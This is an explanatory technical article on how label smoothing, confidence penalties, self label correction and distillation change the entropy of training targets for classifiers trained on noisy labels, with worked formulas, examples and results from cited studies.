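# Why lowering the entropy of training targets can help or hurt generalisation when labels are noisy

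## What is a training target, and what does its entropy measure?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might assign a photograph to one of ten kinds of object. Most modern classifiers are neural networks. Engineers train a network by adjusting its weights until its predictions match the labels on a large set of examples. They hope it will also be right about examples it has never seen, an ability called generalisation. Some of the labels are usually wrong, because annotators make mistakes and because many large datasets were labelled automatically, using the text around images on the web. These errors are called label noise.

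A training target is the list of class probabilities that training pulls the network's prediction towards. Several popular remedies for noisy labels change the target and keep the data and the network as they are. Label smoothing discourages confidence by spreading out the target's probabilities, so that the network is never trained to be completely certain. Self label correction uses the network's confidence by mixing its own prediction into the target, where that prediction may come to outweigh the given label. Both methods have supporters, and much of the argument between them is about entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is.

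### From scores to a loss

For each input, a network computes K numbers, one per class. These are the logits, written z, and they can have any size or sign. The softmax function turns them into a predicted distribution p, whose entries are positive and sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes (cat, dog, fox) and logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

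The label becomes a vector too. The one-hot vector q has a 1 for the labelled class and a 0 for every other class. In ordinary training q is the whole target, but the usual loss, cross-entropy, accepts any probability vector t as its target:

$$H(t, p) = -\sum_k t_k \ln p_k$$

When t is one-hot, only one term survives: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labelled class. If the label in the example is "cat", the loss is 0.41. If it is "fox", the loss is 2.41. (Natural logarithms give these quantities a unit, the nat.)

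The slope of cross-entropy with respect to logit k is p_k − t_k, so a training step raises a logit when its class has less probability than the target gives it, and lowers the logit when its class has more. The size of this slope is the strength of the target's pull on the logit, and the pull vanishes on every logit only when p equals t. A label pulls harder on its own logit when the network gives that class less probability. In the example, the label "cat" pulls on the cat logit with strength 0.33, while the label "fox" pulls on the fox logit with strength 0.91. A wrong label on an image that the network already recognises therefore pulls harder than the right label would.

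Cross-entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(t, p) = H(t) + \mathrm{KL}(t \,\|\, p)$$

The first part, H(t) = −Σ t_k ln t_k, is the entropy of the target. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ t_k ln(t_k / p_k), which is zero when p equals t and positive otherwise. While the target stays fixed, its entropy is constant, so minimising cross-entropy is the same as minimising the KL divergence, and the loss cannot fall below H(t).

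### Entropy and confidence

Entropy, H, runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to ln K, when all K classes are equally likely. Confidence is a distribution's distance from the uniform distribution, u, so it is lowest when entropy is highest. Two common measures of confidence are the largest probability in the distribution and 1 − H/ln K, which takes every class into account and runs from 0 to 1.

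With ten classes, ln K is 2.30 nats, and four distributions mark out the range:

| Distribution over ten classes | Largest probability | Entropy (nats) | 1 − entropy / ln 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot label | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Label smoothed with epsilon 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Noisy labels of one class, 40% symmetric noise | 0.60 | 1.55 | 0.33 |
| Uniform | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0 |

The smoothed label is nine-tenths one-hot and one-tenth uniform, which leaves 0.91 on the labelled class and 0.01 on each of the others. Most of its entropy comes from those nine other entries, which add 0.046 nats each and 0.41 together. Moving less than a tenth of the probability therefore produces more than a fifth of the maximum entropy. As a result, smoothing lowers one confidence measure to 0.91 and the other to 0.78, though both rank the four distributions in the same order.

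The third row describes what happens to a whole class of images when 40% of their labels are wrong and the errors fall evenly on the nine other classes. The right class keeps 0.6 and each wrong class gets 0.044. Entropy here follows a formula that Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, give for a noise rate η:

$$h(\eta) + \eta \ln(K-1)$$

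The first term, h, is the entropy of whether the label is wrong (0.67 nats at 40% noise). The second is the uncertainty about which wrong class the label is (0.88 nats).

Entropy measures how concentrated a distribution is, not whether it is correct. Swapping the class names changes none of the numbers in the table, and a one-hot vector has entropy 0 whether it marks the right class or the wrong one.

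### Where wrong labels come from

Researchers classify label noise by what the errors depend on. Under symmetric noise, every wrong class is equally likely. Under asymmetric noise, mislabelled examples get particular wrong labels, usually those of classes similar to the true one. Under instance-dependent noise, the chance of an error varies from example to example. For example, a blurred photo of a cat is more likely to be labelled "dog" than a sharp one.

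The same noise rate can have quite different effects depending on where the wrong labels go. Suppose there are ten classes and 40% of labels are wrong. If all the errors in a class go to a single other class, the distribution of labels is 0.6 against 0.4, with an entropy of 0.67 nats. That is less than half the entropy of symmetric noise, which spreads the errors evenly over the other nine classes. Noise that goes to a single class is still more dangerous, because the right class leads its strongest rival by 0.2 instead of 0.56. The wrong class becomes the majority once the noise rate passes 50%, whereas with symmetric noise the right class stays ahead until 90% of the labels are wrong.

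Most experiments start from a clean dataset, usually CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 tiny images in ten classes, or CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and deliberately corrupt its labels. For symmetric noise, the experimenter replaces a chosen share of the training labels with random classes. Some experimenters allow the random draw to return the true class and some do not, and papers do not always make clear which they did. If 40% of ten-class labels are redrawn from all ten classes, only 36% of all the labels end up wrong. For asymmetric noise, the survey by Li and Zhu (2024), *Noisy Label Processing for Classification*, gives examples such as relabelling birds as planes, or the handwritten digit 7 as 1. One recipe for instance-dependent noise trains networks on the clean data, averages their predictions, and mislabels the images that the networks found hardest. Li and Zhu point out that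 this imitates the mistakes of networks, which may not be the mistakes of people. CIFAR-10N avoids the problem by using labels from paid human annotators, and every error is known because the original labels are still available.

Other benchmarks contain label noise that arose when the data was collected. Clothing1M has a million training images from shopping websites in 14 classes, each labelled from a keyword in the surrounding text. Li and Zhu give an estimated noise rate of 38.5% for it and lower rates for other web-collected sets: about 20% for WebVision, 18.4% for the recipe collection Food-101N and 8% for ANIMAL-10N. Such datasets are closer to practice, but only a small part of each has clean labels, so for most images nobody can check whether a network was right to ignore the given label.

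### Averaging the noise and memorising it

A network that has learned what cats look like but cannot yet tell individual cat photographs apart must give them all the same prediction. If it trains on a hundred such photographs with 40% symmetric label noise, the sum of their cross-entropy losses is a hundred times the cross-entropy with their average label as the target. The best prediction is therefore the average label, about 0.6 for cat and 0.044 for each of the other nine classes. The top class is correct for every photograph, but the network's confidence is only 60%. It is underconfident because it has fit the noisy labels as well as it can without telling the photographs apart.

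Baygorrea and Gomes trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 512 units, on the handwritten digits of MNIST under 40% symmetric noise. After five passes through the data (epochs), the network predicted the true digit for 95.7% of the images whose labels were wrong. Around the same time, its mean confidence on the training images was 0.61 and its mean entropy was 1.45 nats, near the 0.60 and 1.55 that averaging predicts. Confidence was still rising, so these values match the prediction only at that stage of training. Liu and Lu (2026) similarly explain in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* that a network too small to fit all its noisy labels often predicts the true class even for corrupted examples, and lowers its probabilities to match the share of labels that agree with the predicted class.

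Memorisation begins when a network finds features that distinguish individual photographs. It can then give each one its own label, wrong or right, and drive the loss towards zero. By the end of training, after 200 epochs, Baygorrea and Gomes's network reproduced 98% of the wrong labels. Its mean entropy on the training images had dropped below 0.04 nats, and its accuracy on clean test images had fallen from a peak of 96.5% to 65.9%. At other noise rates of 20%, 60% and 80%, final test accuracy was 85.5%, 43.0% and 20.0%. All four final accuracies equal or slightly exceed the share of correct training labels, which is roughly the accuracy one would get by copying the label of the most similar training image.

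In both phases the target was the same. Each label was a one-hot vector with an entropy of 0 from the first epoch to the last, including the 40% of labels that were wrong. What changed was the entropy of the network's output, which began high, passed through the averaging phase at about 1.5 nats and ended near zero. It is easy to run the two together, since a low-entropy target does push the output towards low entropy. But a noisy dataset with ordinary labels already has targets as sharp as probabilities allow, so a shortage of sharpness in the individual labels cannot be what ails it. A method that sharpens targets can only mean sharper than some blurred alternative, such as a smoothed label or a mixture that includes a hesitant prediction. (Negative label smoothing, which gives the labelled class a weight above 1, leaves the realm of probabilities altogether.)

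### Why networks can do both

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues made it widely known that large networks can memorise arbitrary labels. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one, so that the images held no information about the labels. Inception, a convolutional network with about 1.6 million weights, still reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about chance. The same network, trained on the true labels without regularisation, reached 85.75%. On ImageNet, with over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger version fitted 95.2% of the random labels with no change to its training settings. When they corrupted only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks fitted the training set perfectly at every noise level, and test error rose steadily as the noise increased.

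The average label in the fully random experiment is uniform, with 2.30 nats of entropy. A network confined to general patterns could do no better than output that uniform distribution for every image. A large network has enough capacity to leave this averaging phase, so any protection against fitting the noise has to come from the order in which it learns.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) studied that order in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tracked accuracy through training. Accuracy on clean validation images peaked before the networks fitted the noisy training set, then declined as they fitted it. The number of validation images close to a decision boundary, a rough measure of the learned function's complexity, rose sharply once the networks began fitting the noise. Dropout, which randomly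 switches off units during training, slowed memorisation of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real ones.

Self label correction is built on this finding that networks learn the pattern first and the exceptions afterwards. If a network is right about mislabelled images for part of training, its predictions from that period can be useful as targets. Later results have mostly supported the finding. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports the same order in language models trained on arithmetic with some wrong answers. The models at first gave the correct sum even for problems whose training answer was wrong, with accuracy near 100% on those problems by step 4,000, and memorised the wrong answers later. In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) used an approximation from statistical physics to show that useful features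 appear early and overfitting begins after a training time that grows with the network's width. Test error then rises as the network loses the structure it had found.

Networks do not always fit clean labels before wrong ones, however. Liu and Lu trained two-layer networks on modular arithmetic and found that accuracy on the wrong labels rose earlier than accuracy on the clean ones. They saw the same with a three-layer network on MNIST. They trained on the whole training set at every step instead of the usual small random batches, and they argue that under full-batch training a mislabelled example can influence the network more than a clean one. The gap in speed was modest, but it means that a method that needs an early clean phase depends on the training procedure to produce one.

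Later work has also revised the view that fitting noisy labels harms generalisation. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that neural networks are not the only models that can fit noise and still generalise tolerably. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method, reproduces the partly corrupted CIFAR-10 result. Wilson attributes this to a built-in preference for simple solutions. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object to explanations of this type because, they argue, no theorem ties the simplicity of an individual model to good generalisation. To test when fitting noise does harm, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 images, of which 1,400 were cars with random "cat" or "dog" labels. Small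 and shallow networks got worse as they fitted the cars, as the work of Arpit and colleagues would suggest. Larger, deeper convolutional networks reached their best test accuracy after fitting every random label, and stopping early gave no visible benefit.

The result also held when cats and dogs, instead of cars, received the random labels. But with two classes a random label is right half the time, so the noise rate was about 10%, far below the 40% at which the small MNIST network lost thirty points of accuracy. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová proved that a simpler kind of model, with fixed features, can reach its best test error when it fits the training data perfectly. Researchers don't yet know how deep networks learn features that allow this.

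## How do label smoothing, confidence penalties and label correction change the target?

Label smoothing mixes the one-hot label q with the uniform distribution u, and self label correction mixes it with the network's own prediction p. A confidence penalty is an extra term in the loss, but it can be rewritten algebraically as a change of target. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2020) used this to compare the three methods in *ProSelfLC*, named after their proposed method, Progressive Self Label Correction. They concluded that smoothing and the penalty discourage confident predictions while correction encourages them. Whether correction does encourage them depends on how the training software treats the target.

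### One form for three methods

With epsilon as the mixing weight, the three targets are:

$$t_{\text{smoothing}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,q + \varepsilon\,u$$

$$t_{\text{penalty}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,q - \varepsilon\,p$$

$$t_{\text{correction}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,q + \varepsilon\,p$$

The middle formula needs explaining, because nobody designed the confidence penalty as a target. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, subtracted the entropy of the prediction from the usual loss:

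$$L = -\ln p_y - \beta H(p)$$

Here p_y is the probability of the labelled class, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A confident prediction has little entropy to subtract, so its loss is higher than that of a hesitant prediction with the same p_y. Now multiply the loss by 1 − ε, choosing ε so that β = ε/(1 − ε). This rescaling does not move the minimum, and it gives (1 − ε)H(q, p) − εH(p). The entropy H(p) is the cross-entropy of p with itself, so both terms fit into a single sum:

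$$-\sum_k \big[(1-\varepsilon)q_k - \varepsilon p_k\big] \ln p_k$$

The bracket now stands where the target stands in ordinary cross-entropy.

Wang and colleagues illustrate correction with three classes, p = [0.95, 0.01, 0.04], q = [0, 0, 1] and an epsilon of 0.8. Let the classes be cat, dog and fox again. The network is 95% sure that a photograph shows a cat, and the annotator has labelled it "fox". The corrected target gives cat 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, dog 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, and fox 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.232. The other methods, applied to the same photograph, give quite different vectors:

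| Method | Cat | Dog | Fox | Sum | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Smoothing, epsilon 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.933 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Penalty, epsilon 0.1 | −0.095 | −0.001 | 0.896 | 0.8 | undefined |
| Correction, epsilon 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.001 | 0.904 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Correction, epsilon 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.008 | 0.232 | 1 | 0.59 |

The corrected target in the last row has 0.59 nats of entropy, which is more than the given label (0) or the network's prediction (0.22), and twice as much as the conventionally smoothed label. Mixing two distributions that disagree produces one more spread out than either, at least when both are as sharp as these. Even if the label had been "cat", in agreement with the network, the target would have been [0.96, 0.008, 0.032], with 0.19 nats. So when the method mixes in the prediction at temperature 1, correction makes the target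 softer than the one-hot label it replaces. Sharpening the prediction first, with a temperature below 1, reduces the effect. If correction favours low entropy in any sense, it must do so in the network's output rather than in the target.

The methods also differ in how they spread the leftover probability. Pereyra and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a BMW. A network that assigns a probability of one in a thousand to "Audi" and one in a billion to "carrot" has learned more than a network with those two numbers swapped, though both may be equally sure of "BMW". Label smoothing gives Audi and carrot the same share. Label correction keeps the network's own proportions among all the classes except the labelled one. Wang and colleagues call these proportions the similarity structure of the target.

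### When the top class changes

Under label smoothing, the labelled class keeps the highest probability for any ε below 1, because every class receives ε/K and the labelled class also keeps 1 − ε. At ε = 0.8, the smoothed label for the photograph would be [0.267, 0.267, 0.467], which is much flatter than the original label but still favours "fox".

Under correction the labelled class gets (1 − ε) + εp_y, and a rival class j gets εp_j. The rival comes out on top when

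$$p_j - p_y > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The left side is the rival class's lead over the labelled class in the network's prediction. At an epsilon of 0.5 the lead would have to exceed 1, which is impossible for a softmax output, so the labelled class always stays the most probable class in the target when epsilon is 0.5 or less. At 0.6 the lead must exceed 0.67, and at 0.8 it must exceed 0.25. The cat's lead over the fox is 0.91, so any epsilon above about 0.52 would change the most probable class in this photograph's target from "fox" to "cat".

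Wang and colleagues say the target's most probable class changes when epsilon exceeds 0.5 and the network confidently predicts a class other than the label. The exact condition is a little stricter. If the label is fox, epsilon is 0.8, and the network gives 0.55 to cat and 0.45 to fox, the network disagrees with the label, but the target becomes 0.44 for cat and 0.56 for fox, so fox is still the most probable class.

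### Negative probabilities

The penalty's "target" is not a probability distribution, because its entries for the unlabelled classes are all negative and all its entries add up to 1 − 2ε instead of 1. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the negative values are "against intuition". To show that the labelled class still ranks highest under the penalty, they replace the negative entries with zeros, leaving only the labelled class's positive entry, (1 − ε) − εp_y.

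That repair works for the strengths they tested, which go up to an epsilon of 0.5. It fails for some of the strengths that Pereyra and colleagues preferred. Their best setting for machine translation was a β of 2.5, which corresponds to an epsilon of 0.71. If a network gave "fox" a probability of 0.95 on a photograph labelled "fox", the fox entry at that strength would be about 0.29 − 0.68 = −0.39, the lowest of the three. Taking the top class of this vector as the label would wrongly suggest that the penalty had relabelled the photograph.

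Suppose that a network can fit one example independently of all the others. At the minimum of the loss with a confidence penalty of strength β, every class k other than the label satisfies −ln p_k = H(p) + 1/β, where p is the network's prediction and H(p) is its entropy. The right-hand side is the same for all these classes, so they end with equal probability, and the labelled class ends above them however strong the penalty. The confidence penalty, like label smoothing, therefore cannot teach the network that a cat labelled "fox" is a cat, except indirectly, by giving what it learns from other photographs more influence on its prediction.

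### The claim about entropy

Wang and colleagues base their division of the methods on KL divergences. Since a one-hot label has no entropy, H(q, p) equals KL(q‖p). The cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction is H(u, p) = ln K + KL(u‖p). The entropy of the prediction is H(p) = ln K − KL(p‖u), because the divergence from p to u is the amount by which p falls short of maximum entropy. Substituting these into the three losses gives:

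| Method | Loss, apart from a constant |
|---|---|
| Smoothing | (1 − ε) KL(q‖p) + ε KL(u‖p) |
| Penalty | (1 − ε) KL(q‖p) + ε KL(p‖u) |
| Correction | (1 − ε) KL(q‖p) − ε KL(p‖u) |

Training minimises the loss, so a term with a plus sign pulls the prediction towards uniform and a term with a minus sign pushes it away. Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that, relative to ordinary cross-entropy, label smoothing and the confidence penalty discourage low-entropy predictions, while label correction rewards them. They defend entropy minimisation against the common practice of penalising confidence. In their account, a network that becomes certain of a wrong label generalises badly, and the remedy is to encourage confidence in a better target.

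Pereyra and colleagues observed in 2017 that label smoothing and the confidence penalty differ only in the direction of the KL divergence. (Their printed formula for smoothing has a minus sign in front of KL(u‖p), but the accompanying text correctly describes adding it.) The direction matters because KL(u‖p) grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero, whereas KL(p‖u) can never exceed ln K. For the cat photograph, KL(u‖p) is 1.53 and KL(p‖u) is 0.88.

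As a result, label smoothing and the confidence penalty can differ in strength at the same epsilon. With three classes and an epsilon of 0.1, a network fitting one example on its own stops at a probability of 0.933 for the labelled class under smoothing and about 0.9998 under the penalty. On MNIST, which has ten classes, Pereyra and colleagues found that the best smoothing weight was 0.1 and the best β was 1.0, which corresponds to an epsilon of 0.5. The smoothed loss is lowest at a probability of 0.91 for the labelled class, and the penalised loss at about 0.48. Yet test error was nearly the same, 1.23% with smoothing and 1.17% with the penalty, against 1.28% for dropout. Those labels were clean, and the differences are about as large as the reported error bars of 0.06 points. On CIFAR-10 the best β was only 0.1, which allows a probability of 0.9996.

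Pereyra and colleagues also considered applying the penalty only when the prediction's entropy falls below a threshold, so that the network could learn quickly at first and resist overfitting near the end. In initial experiments the threshold sped up training but added another setting to tune, and they used the penalty without it for most of their results.

### What the gradient does to the logits

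The KL argument has a gap because, in the correction loss, p is both the prediction being trained and part of the target. Training software computes slopes by tracing each quantity back to the network's weights, and the programmer can choose whether it traces the target. If it does, the slope includes the effect of the weights on the target. If the programmer marks the target as a constant, often called detaching or stopping the gradient, the software treats it as a fixed label.

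One line of code can determine whether the gradient passes through the corrected target. In the PyTorch forum thread *Bootstrapped binary cross entropy Loss in pytorch*, a user posted an attempt at an older correction method that mixes 5% of the prediction into the label and detaches the result. The user doubted that the code was right, so the post is poor evidence of what researchers usually do, but it shows how easily either version could end up in an experiment. The ProSelfLC paper defines the loss as a cross-entropy between the corrected target and p, but does not specify whether the gradient passes through the target.

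Suppose first that the target is a constant. The slope of cross-entropy on the logits is p − t, so for correction it is

$$p - (1-\varepsilon)q - \varepsilon p = (1-\varepsilon)(p - q)$$

This is the slope of ordinary cross-entropy, p − q, multiplied by 1 − ε. For the cat photograph it is 0.2 × [0.95, 0.01, −0.96] = [0.19, 0.002, −0.192]. A training step moves each logit against its slope, so it lowers the cat logit and raises the fox logit, at a fifth of the ordinary strength. The update therefore shifts probability from "cat" to "fox", even though the target gives "cat" the highest probability, 0.76.

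Training on this target still moves the prediction towards the given label, because the target is a mixture of the two and lies between them. Here the network gives cat 0.95 and the target gives it 0.76, so a step towards the target lowers the probability of cat. After the step, the software computes a new target from the new prediction, and that target again lies on the label's side. With epsilon below 1, the pull vanishes only when the prediction equals the given label.

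The confidence penalty has the same slope as label correction if its target is treated as a constant. The target's entries add up to 1 − 2ε, so the slope is (1 − 2ε)p − t, which also equals (1 − ε)(p − q). The sign in front of εp, which is meant to determine whether confidence is punished or rewarded, therefore has no effect on training. Pereyra and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the penalty as a term in the loss and differentiating it. With a constant target at temperature 1, label correction pushes every prediction towards its label more weakly than ordinary cross-entropy does, and it does not reward confidence more.

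Weaker pulls could still help with noisy labels if the pulls from wrong labels weaken most. In ProSelfLC, epsilon grows with training time and with the confidence of the prediction, and the mislabelled cat photograph would get an epsilon of about 0.8 at the end of training. Suppose a harder photograph is correctly labelled "cat" and the network predicts [0.40, 0.35, 0.25] for it. Ordinary cross-entropy pulls on the labelled logit with strength 0.60 for the hard photograph and 0.96 for the mislabelled one. Under label correction, the hard photograph gets an epsilon near 0.02, so its pull barely changes, at 0.59, while the wrong label's pull falls to 0.19. Because the photographs share the network's weights, the correct label now has more influence, relative to the wrong one, on what the network learns.

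This amounts to weighting examples, which Wang and colleagues, in their draft of May 2020, list as a different approach from label correction. Such weighting can slow memorisation, but it doesn't push a prediction back to "cat" once it starts to slip. If the prediction for the mislabelled photograph drifts to [0.50, 0.01, 0.49], its confidence drops, epsilon falls to about 0.32, and the pull towards "fox" rises from 0.19 to 0.34. Only what the network learns from other photographs can stop the drift. Wang (2020), the paper's first author, claims in the blog post *CVPR 2021-Progressive Self Label Correction (ProSelfLC) for Training Robust Deep Neural Networks* that ProSelfLC is in theory robust to long training, so early stopping is unnecessary. With a constant target, the formula for the slope doesn't support that, though memorisation may well be slowed enough in a training run of ordinary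 length.

### If the gradient flows through the target

Now let the software trace the target as well. The loss is (1 − ε)H(q, p) + εH(p), and its second term contributes a slope of its own. Pereyra and colleagues give the slope of entropy with respect to logit k:

$$\frac{\partial H(p)}{\partial z_k} = p_k\big(-\ln p_k - H(p)\big)$$

It is negative for classes whose probability is above a certain level and positive for the rest. Minimising entropy therefore raises the logits of the likely classes and lowers those of the unlikely ones. With epsilon treated as a fixed number, the full slope for correction is

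$$(1-\varepsilon)(p_k - q_k) + \varepsilon\, p_k\big(-\ln p_k - H(p)\big)$$

For the confidence penalty, the second term has a minus sign. This is the version in which the two methods are opposites and the KL argument holds.

For the cat photograph, the entropy slope is [−0.164, 0.044, 0.120]. The table gives the total slope on each logit. Training lowers a logit when its total slope is positive and raises it when the total slope is negative.

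| Training method, photograph labelled "fox" | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.950 | 0.010 | −0.960 |
| Smoothing, epsilon 0.1 | 0.917 | −0.023 | −0.893 |
| Correction, epsilon 0.8, constant target | 0.190 | 0.002 | −0.192 |
| Correction, epsilon 0.8, gradient through target | 0.059 | 0.037 | −0.096 |
| Correction, epsilon 0.9, gradient through target | −0.052 | 0.040 | 0.012 |

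Even with the entropy term, an epsilon of 0.8 still pulls the model towards the wrong label, at a tenth of the ordinary strength. The cat logit starts to rise only when epsilon passes about 0.85, and the fox logit starts to fall at about 0.89. ProSelfLC cannot reach those values here, because its epsilon never exceeds 1 − H(p)/ln K, which is 0.80 for this prediction. This limit depends on the number of classes. With a hundred classes and the same three probabilities (the other 97 getting almost nothing), it rises to 0.95, and the update would then strengthen "cat" against the label.

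The entropy term has a stronger effect when the network agrees with the label. If the network predicts [0.04, 0.01, 0.95] for a photograph labelled "fox", where the last entry is fox, ordinary cross-entropy pulls the fox logit up with strength 0.05. Correction with an epsilon of 0.8 pulls it up with strength 0.01, a fifth as much, if the target is constant, and with strength 0.14, nearly three times as much, if the gradient flows through the target. Correction therefore rewards low entropy only when the gradient flows through the target. Because the entropy term rewards certainty about whichever class the network already prefers, it would also push the network towards certainty on a photograph it had got wrong.

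The confidence penalty can reinforce a wrong label. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "fox" and the network confidently predicts "cat". The penalty raises the entropy of the prediction by lowering "cat" and raising "fox", which the wrong label already does. With a β of 0.1, the pull on the fox logit increases from 0.96 to 0.97. The penalty starts to oppose the wrong label only after the network has begun to fit it and become confident in it.

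### Learning from a teacher

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, partly on the predictions of another, the teacher. Wang and colleagues show that one common version has the same form as label correction. It adds to the usual loss the divergence KL(p_T‖p), where p_T is the teacher's prediction. The teacher does not change while the student trains, so the entropy of p_T is a constant, and dropping it leaves a cross-entropy with the target

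$$t_{\text{distillation}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,q + \varepsilon\,p_T$$

Label smoothing fits the form because it is distillation from a teacher that gives every class the same probability for every input. Some kinds of distillation, such as training the student to reproduce the teacher's internal features, do not fit it.

Replacing the student's prediction p with the teacher's prediction p_T changes the update. Suppose the teacher predicts [0.95, 0.01, 0.04] for the cat photograph, so the target is again [0.76, 0.008, 0.232], and the student currently predicts [0.50, 0.20, 0.30]. The slope is [−0.26, 0.19, 0.07], so the student's cat logit rises and its fox logit falls, even though the label is "fox". If the student instead used its own prediction as a constant with the same epsilon, the slope would be [0.10, 0.04, −0.14], which moves the student towards "fox". The teacher's target for "cat"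 stays at 0.76 as the student trains, whereas a target made from the student's own prediction changes with that prediction.

Some self-correcting methods get this benefit without a separate teacher by saving predictions from an earlier stage of training. Wang and colleagues describe two. Joint Optimisation replaces the labels with the network's predictions when a stage ends, which corresponds to an epsilon of 1. Tf-KD trains a network on the given labels and then uses its predictions in a second round. Both methods keep the saved prediction fixed, so if the network was right about the cat photograph at the end of one stage, its target in the next can pull it back to "cat". Wang and colleagues object that someone has to choose the number of stages and when each ends, and that training in stages takes time. ProSelfLC avoids these problems by using the current prediction at every step, but it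 gives up the fixed target.

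## Why can softer targets help when some labels are wrong?

In theory, label smoothing should make noisy labels worse, because on average it changes the targets in the same way as adding symmetric label noise. Suppose that each time a photograph comes up in training, its label is replaced, with probability ε, by a class drawn uniformly at random. Averaged over many draws, the target is (1 − ε)q + εu, where q is the original label as a one-hot vector and u is the uniform distribution over classes. This is exactly the smoothed label. If 20% of the labels in a ten-class dataset have already been redrawn at random, a photograph has its true label with probability 0.82 and each wrong label with probability 0.02. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 changes these averages to 0.748 and 0.028, so the true class leads by 0.72 instead of 0.80.

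But the equivalence holds only on average. A wrong label is the same in every epoch, so a network can memorise it. Smoothing dilutes every label in the same way, so it adds nothing to memorise about an individual photograph. Pereyra and colleagues compared random label errors with smoothing in a language model trained on newspaper text. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, was 78.4 with neither, 77.7 with random errors and 76.6 with smoothing. The difference in memorisation explains why smoothing need not do much harm, but not why it would help with labels that are already wrong.

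### Smoothing against noise correction

*Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* (Lukasik et al., 2020) compares smoothing with loss correction, a family of methods that use the pattern of label errors to undo their effect. One such method, backward correction, changes the target. For the 20% noise above, it gives the labelled class a weight of 1.225 and each other class −0.025. Averaged over the noisy labels of examples from one class, the true class gets 0.82 × 1.225 − 0.18 × 0.025 = 1 and every other class gets 0, so on average the network trains on clean labels. This is negative label smoothing, the reverse of ordinary smoothing, so if it is the right remedy, ordinary smoothing seems to be the wrong one.

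Forward correction keeps the one-hot label and adds the expected noise to the prediction:

$$L = -\ln\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,p_y + \varepsilon/K\big]$$

The network can then predict the clean class while the loss formula accounts for label errors. With an epsilon of 0.2 and ten classes, the loss cannot exceed 3.91, however low a probability the network gives the label.

Lukasik and colleagues redrew 20% of the training labels in three image datasets and measured accuracy on clean test images. On the two CIFAR datasets they trained residual networks with 32 and 56 layers, five times each. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with epsilon set to 0.1 for every method.

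| Dataset and network | One-hot labels | Smoothing | Forward correction | Backward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 32 layers | 57.1 | 60.7 | 61.3 | 53.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 56 layers | 54.9 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 52.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 layers | 80.4 | 84.0 | 80.8 | 77.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 56 layers | 78.0 | 81.0 | 79.7 | 77.3 |

Smoothing gained three to four points in every setting, while backward correction, the method with the theoretical guarantee, lost accuracy. Raising epsilon well above the true noise rate improved all three methods on CIFAR, and forward correction then did best. On ImageNet, smoothing helped less. It raised accuracy from 70.9% to 71.6% at an epsilon of 0.2 but lowered it to 70.6% at 0.6, while forward correction reached 73.4%.

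Lukasik and colleagues also checked what the 32-layer network predicted for its CIFAR-100 training images. Without smoothing, it predicted the true class for 39.9% of the mislabelled images and the wrong label it was trained on for 17.9%. With smoothing at an epsilon of 0.2, those shares were 53.0% and 8.3%. Accuracy on the correctly labelled images also rose a little, from 86.8% to 88.3%.

The unsmoothed network had memorised fewer than a fifth of its wrong labels, whereas the MNIST network of Baygorrea and Gomes reproduced 98% of them. The gains therefore occur in networks that have only partly memorised their wrong labels. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) examines networks that memorise fully, and finds that under symmetric noise, forward correction ends up with the same accuracy as no correction. The loss in the formula above is lowest when p_y is 1, so a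 network that can fit each example separately still minimises its loss by copying the labels. The same limit applies to smoothing, because a smoothed label also ranks the given class first. Smoothing can help only by making memorisation slower or harder, or by reducing how much it lowers the loss.

### Why a wrong label becomes harder to memorise

With a one-hot target, the loss keeps falling as the labelled class's logit pulls further ahead of the others, so the network never has a reason to stop. Smoothing sets a finish line. The loss is lowest when the lead equals

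$$\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/K}{\varepsilon/K}$$

which is 4.5 for ten classes and an epsilon of 0.1. Beyond that lead, the target pulls the logit back. The confidence penalty has a finish line too. Setting its slope to zero gives a lead of 1/(βp_y), or about 2.1 for ten classes at a β of 1, and about 10 at a β of 0.1.

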